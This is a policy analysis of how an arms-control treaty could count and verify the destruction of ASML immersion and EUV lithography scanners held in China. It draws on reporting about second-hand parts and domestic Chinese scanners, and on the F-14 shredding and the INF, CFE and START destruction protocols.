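Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but doubts some of the detail. CTS puts imports of the NXT:1980i at about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. These numbers would mean that Chinese chipmakers took 70 percent of ASML's worldwide immersion sales in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025, despite export controls. Tom's Hardware objects that nobody can reconstruct them from ASML's published accounts. It also notes that ASML never made a model called the NXT:1980i, so the label probably covers two versions, the 1980Di and the faster 1980Fi. It is also unclear how many of the advanced machines still work.

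Another estimate supports the figure for 2024, but it may not be fully independent. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) also arrive at about 90 machines by multiplying the 129 immersion systems ASML shipped worldwide by a Chinese share of 70 percent. The House Select Committee on the CCP had already published that share in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. According to SpaceWar, the committee's figures show the share rising from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. CTS also gives 26 percent for 2022, so CTS, the committee, and Fedasiuk and Torres may all rely on the same data.

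Sales figures provide a rougher check on the estimate. CTS says that Chinese fabs spent more than $13 billion on the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 2025, or about $6.5 billion a year. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's total sales to China in 2024 at nearly $12 billion. The estimate fits within that total, but a somewhat lower one would too.

In a fleet this large, small counting errors are serious. Suppose a treaty lets China keep 100 immersion scanners, and China declares 343 but really has 5 percent more. After inspectors watch 243 being destroyed, China still has about 17 undeclared machines, which put it 17 percent over the limit. Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i in a well-equipped fab could support more than 100,000 chips a year equivalent to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Seventeen could then support 1.7 million, about twice the 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped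 in 2025. China would also have to hide or divert the rest of a production line, which is much harder to conceal than a scanner. In a fleet of 40 EUV scanners, the same 5 percent error would be two machines.

### Used machines, spare parts and upgrades

An owner that loses its lens does not have to wait for ZEISS to make a new one if it can buy another scanner of the same model. Tom's Hardware reports that the NXT:1980Di is readily available second-hand. A refurbisher replaces worn parts, realigns the machine and tests it, which takes much less time than growing crystals and polishing a new lens.

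Suppose inspectors destroy the lenses of 20 scanners in a fleet of 60 and leave the rest of each machine intact. The owner then buys 12 used scanners of the same model, which gives it 52 complete machines, only eight fewer than before. It can also take 20 lasers and 40 wafer stages from the machines without lenses as spare parts for the other 52. A limit on imports of used scanners would have prevented most of this recovery, whichever module the inspectors destroyed.

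Fedasiuk and Torres judge that assembling a scanner from separately bought parts is much harder and slower than buying a complete one, so whole machines are the greater concern. Parts are more useful to an owner who already has similar machines and people who know them. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs are already using outside engineers and grey-market parts to patch up older ASML scanners, in case the United States and its allies stop ASML from servicing them.

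Access to servicing therefore also affects how long restoration takes. Fedasiuk and Torres write that these scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does it on site in China. An owner rebuilding a scanner without ASML's help would probably need longer to align it and might end up with worse overlay. How much worse is unknown, and the delay would shrink as local engineers gained experience.

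Retiring only the best models is risky because fabs can upgrade older machines or move them to more demanding work. Brown and Khan warn that a company could also transfer whole scanners or key parts from an ordinary fab to a restricted one. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on software that unlocks settings useful for multipatterning. But software cannot make an old stage as accurate as a new one, so the 45 older scanners in the CTS count would not easily replace the 298 newer ones. Stages and encoders salvaged from retired NXT machines might improve the older scanners' accuracy, which is a reason to destroy those parts along with the lens.

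### When a state can build its own scanners

In July 2026, Reuters reported that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun producing immersion scanners. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, the plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. These figures came from the news site The Information, and the company has published nothing.

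Reports conflict on whether fabs have received the machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had delivered its first five. A few days later, Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin* said deliveries were still expected. Either way, fabs would use the first units for testing rather than volume production.

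HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that Aishengna's machines trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality. Aishengna has not disclosed their throughput or overlay, according to Tom's Hardware. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype, from a company whose engineers Aishengna absorbed, with a 2008 ASML model. Many critical components still come from Japan, and delays in getting them have held 2026 output to about five machines.

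AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* appeared in June, a month before the production news. It predicts that Chinese scanners capable of making 7-nanometer chips will reach large-scale use around the mid-2030s. One of its methods treats the Chinese prototype of 2025 as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. After 2007, ASML took eight years to produce a scanner capable of 7 nanometers, and TSMC took eleven to make such chips commercially. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The other method compares when the Chinese and global industries started and gives 2032 to 2038. Both methods depend on ASML's history and the same TSMC milestone, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be.

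This forecast concerns large-scale use, so five test machines do not contradict it. In an October interview, ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Brown likewise said that China would not make enough scanners suitable for AI chips until sometime in the 2030s. @lithos_graphein wrote in November that even estimates of 2030 for more advanced Chinese immersion scanners were wrong. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and predicted in March that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030.

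Domestic production limits how long destruction remains effective. If inspectors destroy d imported scanners, and the state can build p scanners a year, each with a fraction q of an imported machine's output, it recovers the lost capacity in

d / (p × q)

years. For 100 destroyed scanners, a state that builds 20 a year of equal quality needs five years. If each does half the work, it needs ten. At 100 a year and half the output, it needs only two. The state doesn't have to make a lens that fits an ASML scanner, because it can build a complete machine around its own design. Destroying imported lenses then buys little time unless the treaty also limits the production of new ones. Inspectors would have to monitor the domestic lens factories, and while Chinese scanners depend on Japanese parts, Japan could help by controlling exports.

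A domestic maker can also learn from retired scanners. AI Futures Project thinks that taking imported machines apart may speed up Chinese development. @lithos_graphein argues that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, Aishengna could study them part by part and collect operating data that even the fabs cannot now see. This is an informed but untested prediction. Engineers need only one or two intact machines to study, so destroying 100 scanners would hardly slow copying if the state kept another 200.

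Destroying ASML's scanners might even help China's domestic maker find customers. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese fabs have avoided domestic scanners because ASML's give better yields and throughput, and that a toolmaker needs fabs to run real wafers on its machines to improve them. Losing the ASML machines would give fabs a reason to work with the domestic maker. The effect may be modest, because China has required fabs since the end of 2025 to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. It would be strongest under a treaty that destroyed imported scanners but let fabs replace them with Chinese ones, so a limit on immersion scanners should count machines from every maker.

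## What has happened to retired and second-hand scanners

No state has retired a scanner under foreign inspection. But owners retire and resell scanners commercially, and parts from old machines have reportedly ended up in new ones. Most of the evidence is journalism based on unnamed sources. A better-documented case from outside chipmaking is the United States' shredding of retired fighter jets, which it began in 2007 to keep their parts from Iran.

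### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Nearly everything public about China's EUV prototype comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said a team including former ASML engineers had completed the machine in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The team had tried and failed to match the size of an ASML scanner, so it built a machine many times larger to get more power. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips.

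The two people said the project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets. Intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. One of the two people and another source said the prototype also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It is not clear whether those components were second-hand or new. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

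The "older ASML machines" were probably mostly DUV scanners. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, and Chinese fabs own hundreds of DUV scanners. Motors, sensors and stage parts from a DUV scanner could help someone build an EUV machine, but the lenses could not, because glass absorbs EUV light.

Auctions are the best-documented part of the supply chain. The sources said that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment. Reuters reviewed listings on Alibaba Auction and found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. The listings do not connect any particular machine to the Shenzhen laboratory.

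The project also has about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble old components from EUV and DUV scanners to study them. A camera films each desk, and staff who successfully reassemble a component receive a bonus. The sources called this work key to China's lithography efforts. If their account is right, at least some EUV components have reached China, even if no complete machine has.

The sources said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The team had also struggled to obtain optics like those from ZEISS. One source said that a research institute in Changchun had integrated EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed significant refinement. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

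Within days, Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* described the prototype as unfit for any kind of manufacturing. Jacobs, who relies on that article, calls the machine nonfunctional, which goes too far if it generates EUV light, as Reuters' sources say. Salvaged parts could still have helped the team despite the missing optics and software.

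According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (July 2026), most industry experts thought China might need a decade to build a fully functional EUV machine, but they conceded that it was progressing faster than expected.

In a separate project, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source in October 2026 that it said had 90 percent Chinese-made components. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States to relax its export controls. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company claimed an output of over 15 watts but did not switch the source on at the exhibition. The company probably measured the output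 at the plasma. The ASML source that Fomenkov described in 2019 produced about 1,300 watts at that point, nearly 90 times as much.

### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked ASML's leaders whether one of its EUV machines might have reached China (summarized in Jacobs, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*). After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". In it, ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned ones, none of them in China. ASML also wrote that it can automatically detect any interruption, abnormal behavior or lost connection across the fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help because the move requires special handling.

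Anonymous US officials said they had evidence that ASML had shipped special transport equipment and other components for EUV systems to Chinese customers. They provided no documents and did not claim to have proof that an EUV machine was operating in China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports that the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions about proof.

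ASML denied shipping China an EUV machine or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. The denial does not rule out shipments of parts that fit both EUV and DUV scanners, or shipments by other companies. Some industry experts told The Economist that EUV components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, though many thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had. People briefed on Lutnick's allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister said on July 2 that his government was not investigating it.

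No public evidence supports the claim that a complete machine reached China. Many outlets covered the allegation, but most were repeating Bloomberg's report, so the amount of coverage does not make it more credible.

The 26 decommissioned machines matter more for a treaty than the allegation does. They make up about 8 percent of the 340 that ASML has accounted for, and little is public about what happened to them. According to AI Directory, a minor website, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said that every EUV machine is either in monitored use or has been "dismantled and returned". Even if the site quotes him accurately, his statement does not show whether ASML scrapped the returned machines, refurbished them or kept their modules as spares. ASML has not published which models were retired, when they were retired or what happened to their optics.

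Each of the 26 machines had its own projection optics, the module that is hardest to replace. If every set survived, the world would have 26 spare sets, more than half the number ASML needed for the 48 EUV systems it delivered in 2025. Some would fit only older models. A treaty body would need to know where these sets were to calculate how many scanners a state might restore.

Remote monitoring cannot supply this information, because a scanner can send data about its condition only while it has power and a network connection. If a machine in daily use suddenly goes offline, ASML can call the fab or send an engineer, which makes it hard to steal a working scanner unnoticed. But a decommissioned machine is supposed to be offline, so ASML cannot tell remotely whether it is in a locked warehouse, on a ship or cut to pieces. Nor can ASML remotely monitor parts such as mirrors once they have been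 removed, since they have no network connection.

ASML's claim about transport is similarly limited. Moving a scanner so that it will work again requires special equipment and great care, but someone who only wants the parts can accept damage that would ruin the whole machine. If the US allegation about transport equipment is true, ASML was also not the only organization equipped to move EUV machines.

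Inspectors would therefore need to take physical control of a scanner before it goes offline. While the machine is still running, they could record the serial numbers of its main modules and check them against ASML's data. They could then keep the modules under seal or observation until a crew destroyed them. If the inspectors arrived after the owner had dismantled the machine, they could learn from ASML's monitoring data when it had stopped, but not whether the parts in front of them came from it.

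### How the United States shredded its F-14s

In the 1970s, when Iran was an ally, the United States let it order about 80 F-14 Tomcats, an American naval fighter. After the 1979 revolution, Iran had to find spare parts without American help, and smugglers tried to supply them. In 1985, investigators arrested eight suspects over alleged thefts of F-14 parts from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (Michigan Public, 2026). In 1998, a man pleaded guilty to attempting to smuggle parts to Iran and received a five-year prison sentence.

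When the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, Iran was the only country still trying to keep the type flying. The Pentagon at first planned to destroy the parts that fitted only the F-14 and sell thousands of others that also fitted other aircraft. It stopped the sales after the Associated Press revealed in January 2007 that buyers for Iran, China and other countries were exploiting weak controls on military surplus (*Shredding F-14s To Keep Parts From Iran*, Associated Press via CBS News, July 2007). Some middlemen lied about who they were to get into the sales. Others bought parts that American companies had acquired at Pentagon auctions and were not allowed to export. The military had also mistakenly auctioned some sensitive items that it was supposed to destroy.

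Whole aircraft also escaped destruction. In March 2007 the US immigration and customs agency announced that federal agents had seized four F-14s, three of them from air museums (ICE 2007). Navy rules had required the military to cut up retired aircraft, but three of the four had passed to private owners in the late 1990s as "scrap metal". The fourth had gone to the producers of a television series. An ICE official described the planes as relatively pristine. The agency did not claim that parts from them had reached Iran, but the case shows that a document listing a machine as scrap is not evidence that anyone has broken it.

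The Pentagon then chose to destroy the aircraft completely. In the first phase, a contractor, TRI-Rinse, demolished 23 F-14s at an air base in Arizona. A shearing machine with pincers ripped each plane apart, and a shredder reduced it to pieces about two feet square. Neither machine could cut the steel and titanium landing gear, so workers cut it by hand with a torch. Crews then searched the debris for anything still useful. Destroying one plane took no more than a working day.

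The work on the 23 planes cost about $900,000, or roughly $39,000 per plane. That is about 0.1 percent of the $38 million that an F-14 had cost. No foreign inspectors took part, so the figure does not include the cost of inspection by them.

HeraldNet's *F-14s torn apart to deny Iran parts* (2007) reports that the Navy planned to destroy all its remaining F-14s. A base held 165 of them at the last count. National security experts considered the effort more symbolic than practical, because Iran's planes were an early version and would face more advanced weapons even if they could fly. There is no public estimate of how many flying hours Iran lost because of the shredding. Senator Ron Wyden supported the demolition but wanted a law against selling F-14 parts to anyone except museums. He did not trust the Pentagon's internal rules, which he said had changed over time.

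Sorting parts for sale would be risky with scanners too. If an owner is allowed to keep the parts that fit other models, inspectors have to classify thousands of components correctly and track any that leave the site. Shredding everything avoids both tasks but destroys parts that permitted scanners could use.

A size limit of two feet would also be too large. An EUV collector mirror is 65 centimeters across, slightly more than two feet, so cutting it to that size could leave it nearly whole. Encoders, sensors and droplet nozzles could survive intact. A procedure for scanners would need to require smaller pieces or list the components that the crew must break individually.

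The Pentagon also had an easier task than treaty inspectors would have. It wanted the planes destroyed, and its contractor had no obvious reason to save parts for Iran. A state that gives up scanners reluctantly may try to keep the best modules, so inspectors would have to guard against swapped parts as well as careless sorting.

### Assembling a scanner from scrap, repairing one and copying one

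In its coverage of the ASML dispute, Tom's Hardware writes that nobody could build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts or reverse engineer one from its components. Even if scrap cannot be assembled into a working scanner, it may still help someone copy or repair one. Assembling a scanner requires every module, but a repairer needs only the one that broke, and a copier can learn from any single piece.

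Suppose a scanner has seven essential modules, and a buyer has an even chance of finding a usable example of each. If the chances are independent, the buyer can collect all seven with probability

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percent. The chance of finding the one module needed for a repair is 50 percent. The chance of finding at least one module to study is more than 99 percent. Real markets do not work so neatly, but the example explains why a trade in parts can be useless for assembling scanners and still valuable for other purposes.

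The Shenzhen prototype fits the first claim, since parts from many sources had not produced a machine that could make chips. But the claim applies only to incomplete or mismatched parts. ASML delivers scanners in pieces, so an owner who carefully dismantled a working one and kept every module would still have the parts to rebuild it.

The second claim is false for immersion scanners, if the reporting is right. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarizes a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs have obtained wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems through secondary markets. Some of these parts came from scanners that were in use outside China until they were dismantled. Better stages and sensors can reduce overlay errors, but the report gives no count of the upgraded machines, so the size of the effect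 is unknown.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Chinese chipmakers still use ASML's DUV machines for their most advanced processors. They acquired most of these machines either before the export controls or second-hand from other countries.

The strongest evidence that salvaged parts can help someone copy an immersion scanner concerns the projection lens, the scanner's hardest module to replace. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that an advanced Chinese immersion scanner from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses made by ZEISS. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* adds that ZEISS says it supplies lithography optics only to ASML, and that industry sources say such parts can become available on China's secondary market. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on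 German lenses*, notes that her outlet had not independently verified the report. Nobody has publicly traced a lens from an ASML scanner to a Chinese one, so the lenses could also have come from spare-parts stocks.

According to Techzine, Yuliangsheng aims to produce twelve machines by the end of 2026. Aishengna, the state-owned company, planned to produce about five in 2026. Reuters' source in The Straits Times said that Aishengna had absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, and the two companies share an address, so the two figures may be conflicting estimates for the same product.

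If each Chinese-made scanner needs a ZEISS lens, the supply of salvaged lenses limits how many China can build. Suppose a treaty lets China keep 100 of its estimated 343 imported immersion scanners and lets the owners salvage the lenses from the other 243. Those lenses would be enough for China to build twelve scanners a year for about 20 years. Destroying the lenses along with the imported scanners would remove that supply.

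Chinese lens makers may eventually end this dependence on ZEISS lenses. Techzine reports that Huawei's investment arm and another Huawei-backed fund have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes ultra-precise optics. Destroying ZEISS lenses would slow domestic production only until a Chinese company could make good enough lenses. There is no public date for that.

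## What the missile and tank treaties required to be broken

The Pentagon had no foreign government to convince when it shredded its F-14s. Under an arms-control treaty, the owner of a weapon often wants to keep as much of it as possible, while rivals want to be sure that the owner cannot use what is left. Three treaties from the end of the Cold War regulate the destruction of weapons in unusual detail. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited tanks, other armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe. The START treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles and bombers.

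Each treaty has a binding annex, called a protocol, on how to destroy the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists hosts all three: the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) for INF, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) for CFE, and the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* for START. NTI's *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* records that the INF Treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. Both sides had finished the destruction long before then.

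The protocols are good evidence of what rival governments were willing to sign, but not of how well crews carried out the work. The explanations for the rules come from American analyses of the treaties, so the Soviet reasons are known only secondhand.

### Cutting up an SS-20 launcher

The SS-20 was a Soviet ballistic missile with three warheads, which crews moved around and fired from a heavy truck. A mechanism called the erector raised the missile upright, while supports held the truck level. To eliminate the launcher under the INF protocol, a crew had to:

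1. remove the erector from the chassis;
2. cut every component of the erector into two roughly equal pieces, away from assembly joints;
3. remove the launch support equipment, including the instrument compartments on the outside;
4. cut the mountings for the erector and the supports off the chassis;
5. cut the supports in two, again away from assembly joints;
6. cut off at least 0.78 meters of the chassis behind the rear axle.

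This left a slightly shorter truck with its engine, cab and wheels. It could still drive, but it could not raise a missile and had no mountings for a new erector.

The protocol does not explain the figure of 0.78 meters. The minimums for two other Soviet launchers were 1.10 meters (SS-12) and 0.85 meters (SS-23), so the drafters apparently considered each vehicle separately. A shorter chassis was presumably less suitable for carrying a missile, and an inspector could later recognize it with a tape measure.

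The requirement for the American Pershing II launcher was stricter, because the crew had to cut its chassis in half. The difference probably reflects how useful the vehicles were for other work. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*, START let owners reuse launcher trucks because the Soviets wanted to put military equipment to productive economic use. Crews still had to cut trailers and railcars in half.

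The Soviets were allowed to keep the trucks, but after finishing the INF procedure on SS-23 launchers, they welded sections back onto some of the vehicles. The START negotiators responded by requiring crews to cut the removed piece of chassis in two as well, and by banning any attachment that lengthened the chassis again. Crews also had to halve the mountings, which INF had only required them to cut off. START was more lenient about the erector, requiring crews to halve only the framework that held the missile rather than every component.

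A scanner treaty that let owners reuse part of a machine would need a similar ban on putting parts back. That ban would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can see from outside that a truck is too long but not whether a scanner has new mirrors.

### Destroying a tank

The CFE protocol allows four ways to destroy a tank: cutting, explosives, crushing and smashing. Before cutting, the crew removes the turret and the equipment that operates the weapons.

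The crew then disables the gun in three places. A block closes the barrel for firing at the breech, the rear end of the gun. The crew must either weld this block to the ring around it in at least two places or cut through at least one side of the ring. It must also cut the barrel in two no more than 100 millimeters from the ring. Finally, it must sever one of the two trunnions, the pivots on which the gun tilts, along with that trunnion's mount in the turret.

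The remaining cuts are in the hull. The crew removes two sections from the rim of the opening where the turret sits. Each must span at least 60 degrees and measure at least 200 millimeters from its inner to its outer edge, so the opening loses at least a third of its rim. The crew then cuts the openings for the final drives (the gears that turn the tracks) out of both sides of the hull.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* describes the aim of destroying a tank as removing its most threatening capabilities, namely its firepower, mobility and armor protection. Its notes on artillery explain that the protocol requires crews to destroy both the tube and the breech because some guns have replaceable tubes. If a crew destroyed only the tube, the owner could mount a spare on the old breech and use the gun again. An EUV scanner's collector mirror is also replaceable, so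 if a crew destroyed only the mirror, the owner could install a spare and use the scanner again.

A crew that destroys a tank with explosives must fire four charges at once: one in the gun tube, one on the outside of the hull, one inside the hull and one inside the turret. A crew that crushes the tank must make both the hull and the turret at least 20 percent narrower, and must also cut the gun. A crew that smashes the tank drops a heavy steel ball on it until the hull has cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one. The blows must also disable a trunnion and visibly deform the breech ring, and the barrel must be visibly cracked or bent.

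A state may destroy each tank by any of the four methods, but the methods do not cause the same damage. Smashing, for instance, need not touch the final drives. The negotiators presumably accepted this because a tank with a cracked hull and a bent gun is useless even if its drives still work.

A scanner treaty could also offer a choice of methods, as long as each reliably broke the same critical parts. A steel ball might wreck a scanner's frame but leave some of the small mirrors inside the illuminator intact. Engineers would have to test each method on real modules before a treaty could treat the methods as equivalent.

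### Where to cut, and with what

All three protocols contain rules against cutting at assembly joints. If a crew separates two parts where a factory bolted them together, a mechanic can bolt them back together. The START protocol requires crews to cut a heavy bomber's fuselage at a place that is "obviously not an assembly joint", so inspectors don't have to argue over drawings. CFE requires crews to cut a combat aircraft's fuselage into three parts, and any joints near the cuts must end up inside the severed pieces.

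This rule is useful only inside a scanner's modules, because an owner could separate the source, the stages and the projection optics without cutting anything. Sawing through a mirror makes it useless, and a severed metrology frame would be hard to weld back together with its original accuracy. But a wafer stage cut into two equal pieces might still contain working motors and sensors.

Cutting every component in half, as INF required for the erector, would also be impractical. Most of the roughly 20,000 parts in a standard set of EUV projection optics are probably of little use without the mirrors. It would be better to name the essential parts, as START did with the erector's framework.

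INF and CFE let owners choose their own tools. According to the American analysis of CFE, for example, a crew may use either plastic explosive or TNT, so long as the tank ends up in the required condition. This lets a state use the equipment it has, and inspectors need to check only the result. Most results are easy to see or measure, such as the length of a piece or the width of a hull.

Detailed rules can leave gaps, so CFE also has a general rule that, unless the protocol provides otherwise, destruction must prevent the item's further use or restoration for military purposes. The American analysis calls this provision critical because it applies when someone questions whether a state has complied with the detailed steps. With such a rule in a scanner treaty, an owner that had made every listed cut could not claim compliance if the machine could obviously still be repaired.

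Treaty drafters would need to think more carefully about what damage to require for optics than for tanks, because a visibly damaged mirror may still be repairable. Inspectors could judge the result by eye only if the mirror were broken into small pieces.

### Presenting and identifying the item

Under CFE, a state must bring each item to a declared site with a minimum set of parts. For a tank, these are the hull, the turret and the main gun, including the breech and trunnions. For a combat aircraft, the fuselage is enough. The parts must arrive as a "complete assembly". According to the CFE analysis, this means that the listed parts must be joined together, but other parts may be missing. The negotiators wanted to stop states from collecting parts from derelict tanks, presenting them as a dismantled tank and taking credit for destroying it.

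A scanner treaty would need the same rule, because a fab could otherwise submit a set of worn-out or rejected modules and keep the good ones. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the parts belonged to that particular machine, because a scanner secretly fitted with rejected mirrors would still count as a complete assembly.

The INF treaty required an inspector to confirm and record the type and number of items just before destruction began. For missiles designed for mobile launchers, START also required inspectors to read a unique identifier, so they could tell which missile it was. START's rule is closer to what a scanner needs, but each important module would need its own identifier, because one on the whole machine would not reveal a swapped module.

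INF also prevented owners from using the destruction as an experiment. Crews could burn a rocket stage only after an inspector had checked that it carried no instruments for collecting data, and the inspector then had to watch it until the burning ended. A party that eliminated missiles by launching them could not collect flight data, except unencrypted data for range safety. The owner of a retired scanner could likewise learn from its destruction by having engineers measure every part as they dismantle it. If a treaty is also meant to slow copying, it should forbid taking modules apart further than their destruction requires.

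Inspectors did not always have to watch the destruction. START gave them no right to inspect the destruction of missile silos, which satellites could monitor. The crew had to dig out the silo to at least eight meters deep or blow it up to at least six meters deep, then leave the hole visible for 90 days after the period allowed for the work. For bombers, the START analysis says that constant observation would have taken too long, so inspectors could confirm the type of aircraft and leave the rest of the monitoring to satellites. Scanners are indoors, and satellite images could not show whether a mirror in a scrapyard was the right one, so inspectors would have to be present throughout the destruction.

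After an INF elimination, the inspection team leader and a representative of the owner both signed a confirmation. START required inspectors to write a factual report of what they had seen, and the governments decided later whether the other side had complied. That division of labor would suit scanners, since inspectors could record serial numbers and broken parts on site, and specialists at home could judge whether the damage was enough.

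### Accidents, museum pieces and small fleets

The treaties make exceptions for items that a state loses or wants to display. The INF Treaty let each side put 15 missiles, 15 launch canisters and 15 launchers on static display after disabling them. A party that lost an item in an accident had to report it within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site.

CFE has quotas, which it calculates from the number of items a state declared when it signed:

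- Accidents may account for up to 1.5 percent of each category. The state must report an accident within seven days and send evidence within 90.
- Static display may account for 1 percent or eight items, whichever is greater. A state may also keep two of each type in working order for museums.
- Use as ground targets may account for up to 2.5 percent of the tanks.
- Target practice in the air may account for up to 200 combat aircraft per state.

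The quota for target aircraft exists partly because the negotiators could not agree on a right to inspect their destruction. Apart from accidents, use as a target was the only way to destroy an item away from a declared site. For both target use and accidents, the treaty allowed weaker evidence but limited how often a state could rely on it.

These quotas would be far too generous for scanners. One percent of any fleet smaller than 800 is less than eight, so the fixed number would apply. A state with 40 EUV scanners could put eight of them, or 20 percent, on display. The right to keep two working machines of each type would be worse, because a state with five models of immersion scanner could keep ten. By Brown and Khan's estimate for the NXT:1980i, ten such scanners could support the production of more than a million AI chips a year. A museum doesn't need a working lens, so a scanner treaty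 could require crews to destroy the optics of anything on display.

A percentage works better for accidents. In a fleet of 40, 1.5 percent is less than one scanner, so the owner could not write off any machine as an accident without inspection. START is stricter about equipment that is damaged but still exists, which the owner has to eliminate by the normal procedure, including inspection. The same rule for scanners would settle most cases in which an owner claims to have scrapped a broken one.

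CFE does not require photographs of accidents, because aircraft often disappear at sea. A scanner is used inside a building, and even a severe fire would leave tonnes of wreckage, so inspectors could insist on seeing the remains in almost every case.

### What owners could keep

The protocols list the parts that a crew must break, and owners can generally keep the rest. CFE gives states an explicit right to remove, keep and use unlisted parts. The table shows how this applies to seven kinds of item. For the CFE items, the last column gives examples of unlisted parts.

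| Item | Treaty | What the crew must break | What the owner may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 missile | INF | Rocket stages, motor cases, nozzles and front section | Nuclear devices and guidance elements |
| SS-20 launcher | INF | Erector, supports and rear end of the chassis | The rest of the truck |
| Tank, by cutting | CFE | Gun, one trunnion mount, turret opening and final-drive openings | Engine, sights and radios |
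| Towed gun, by cutting | CFE | Tube, breech, left trunnion and trails (the rear legs) | Wheels and sights |
| Combat aircraft | CFE | Fuselage | Wings, engines and electronics |
| Attack helicopter, by cutting | CFE | Tail boom and at least two transmission mounts | Engines and rotors |
| Heavy bomber | START | Fuselage, including the tail, and the connection to the wings | Engines and equipment outside the airframe |

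The most controversial exception was for nuclear devices. Senator Jesse Helms, the leading opponent of the INF Treaty, complained that it spared the part of the weapon that kills people (Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*). He also called the treaty seriously flawed because it did not require destroying the warheads' nuclear material (the Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*). Several senators dismissed this as a "red herring" and replied that the pact was never meant to destroy warheads (the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Call Helms’ INF Criticism a ‘Red Herring’*).

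The Reagan White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) gave the Senate several reasons for exempting warheads and guidance elements from destruction. It argues that destroying them would be meaningless unless the treaty also banned making new ones, and that such a ban would be extremely hard to verify because warheads are small. The United States also wanted to reuse the nuclear material. *Time* reports that officials had another reason, which was to hide sensitive technology from Soviet inspectors.

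The CFE treaty requires states to destroy only an aircraft's fuselage because several of them insisted on salvaging the wings. Allowing salvage also made sense because the treaty limited the number of complete tanks and aircraft, and each state could keep many of them. An engine from a destroyed tank could keep a permitted one running without raising the number of tanks above the limit. However, the negotiators agreed that states could not use the hull, turret or gun to build new equipment.

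### Why these exceptions suit scanners badly

The closest scanner equivalent of a tank's hull is the frame that supports the modules. If a treaty copied the missile and tank rules too literally, a crew might cut the frame in two and let the owner take away the projection optics, illuminator, stages and source, which are the valuable parts.

For example, a state that had 60 scanners of one model and retired 20 in this way would have 40 frames but still have 60 sets of optics. It could get back to 60 working scanners by building or buying 20 frames. A frame has to be rigid and precise, and there is no public estimate of how long one takes to make, but it would probably be much easier to make than a set of EUV mirrors. Even without new frames, the state would have 20 sets of spare modules for the scanners it kept.

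The American arguments for sparing warheads and guidance elements are also weaker for scanners. Destroying EUV optics would be meaningful because ZEISS is the only maker and a treaty could control its deliveries. Destroying the lenses of immersion scanners would achieve less if China learned to make good enough replacements. Size is also less of an obstacle, because a 2-tonne set of EUV projection optics is harder to hide than a warhead.

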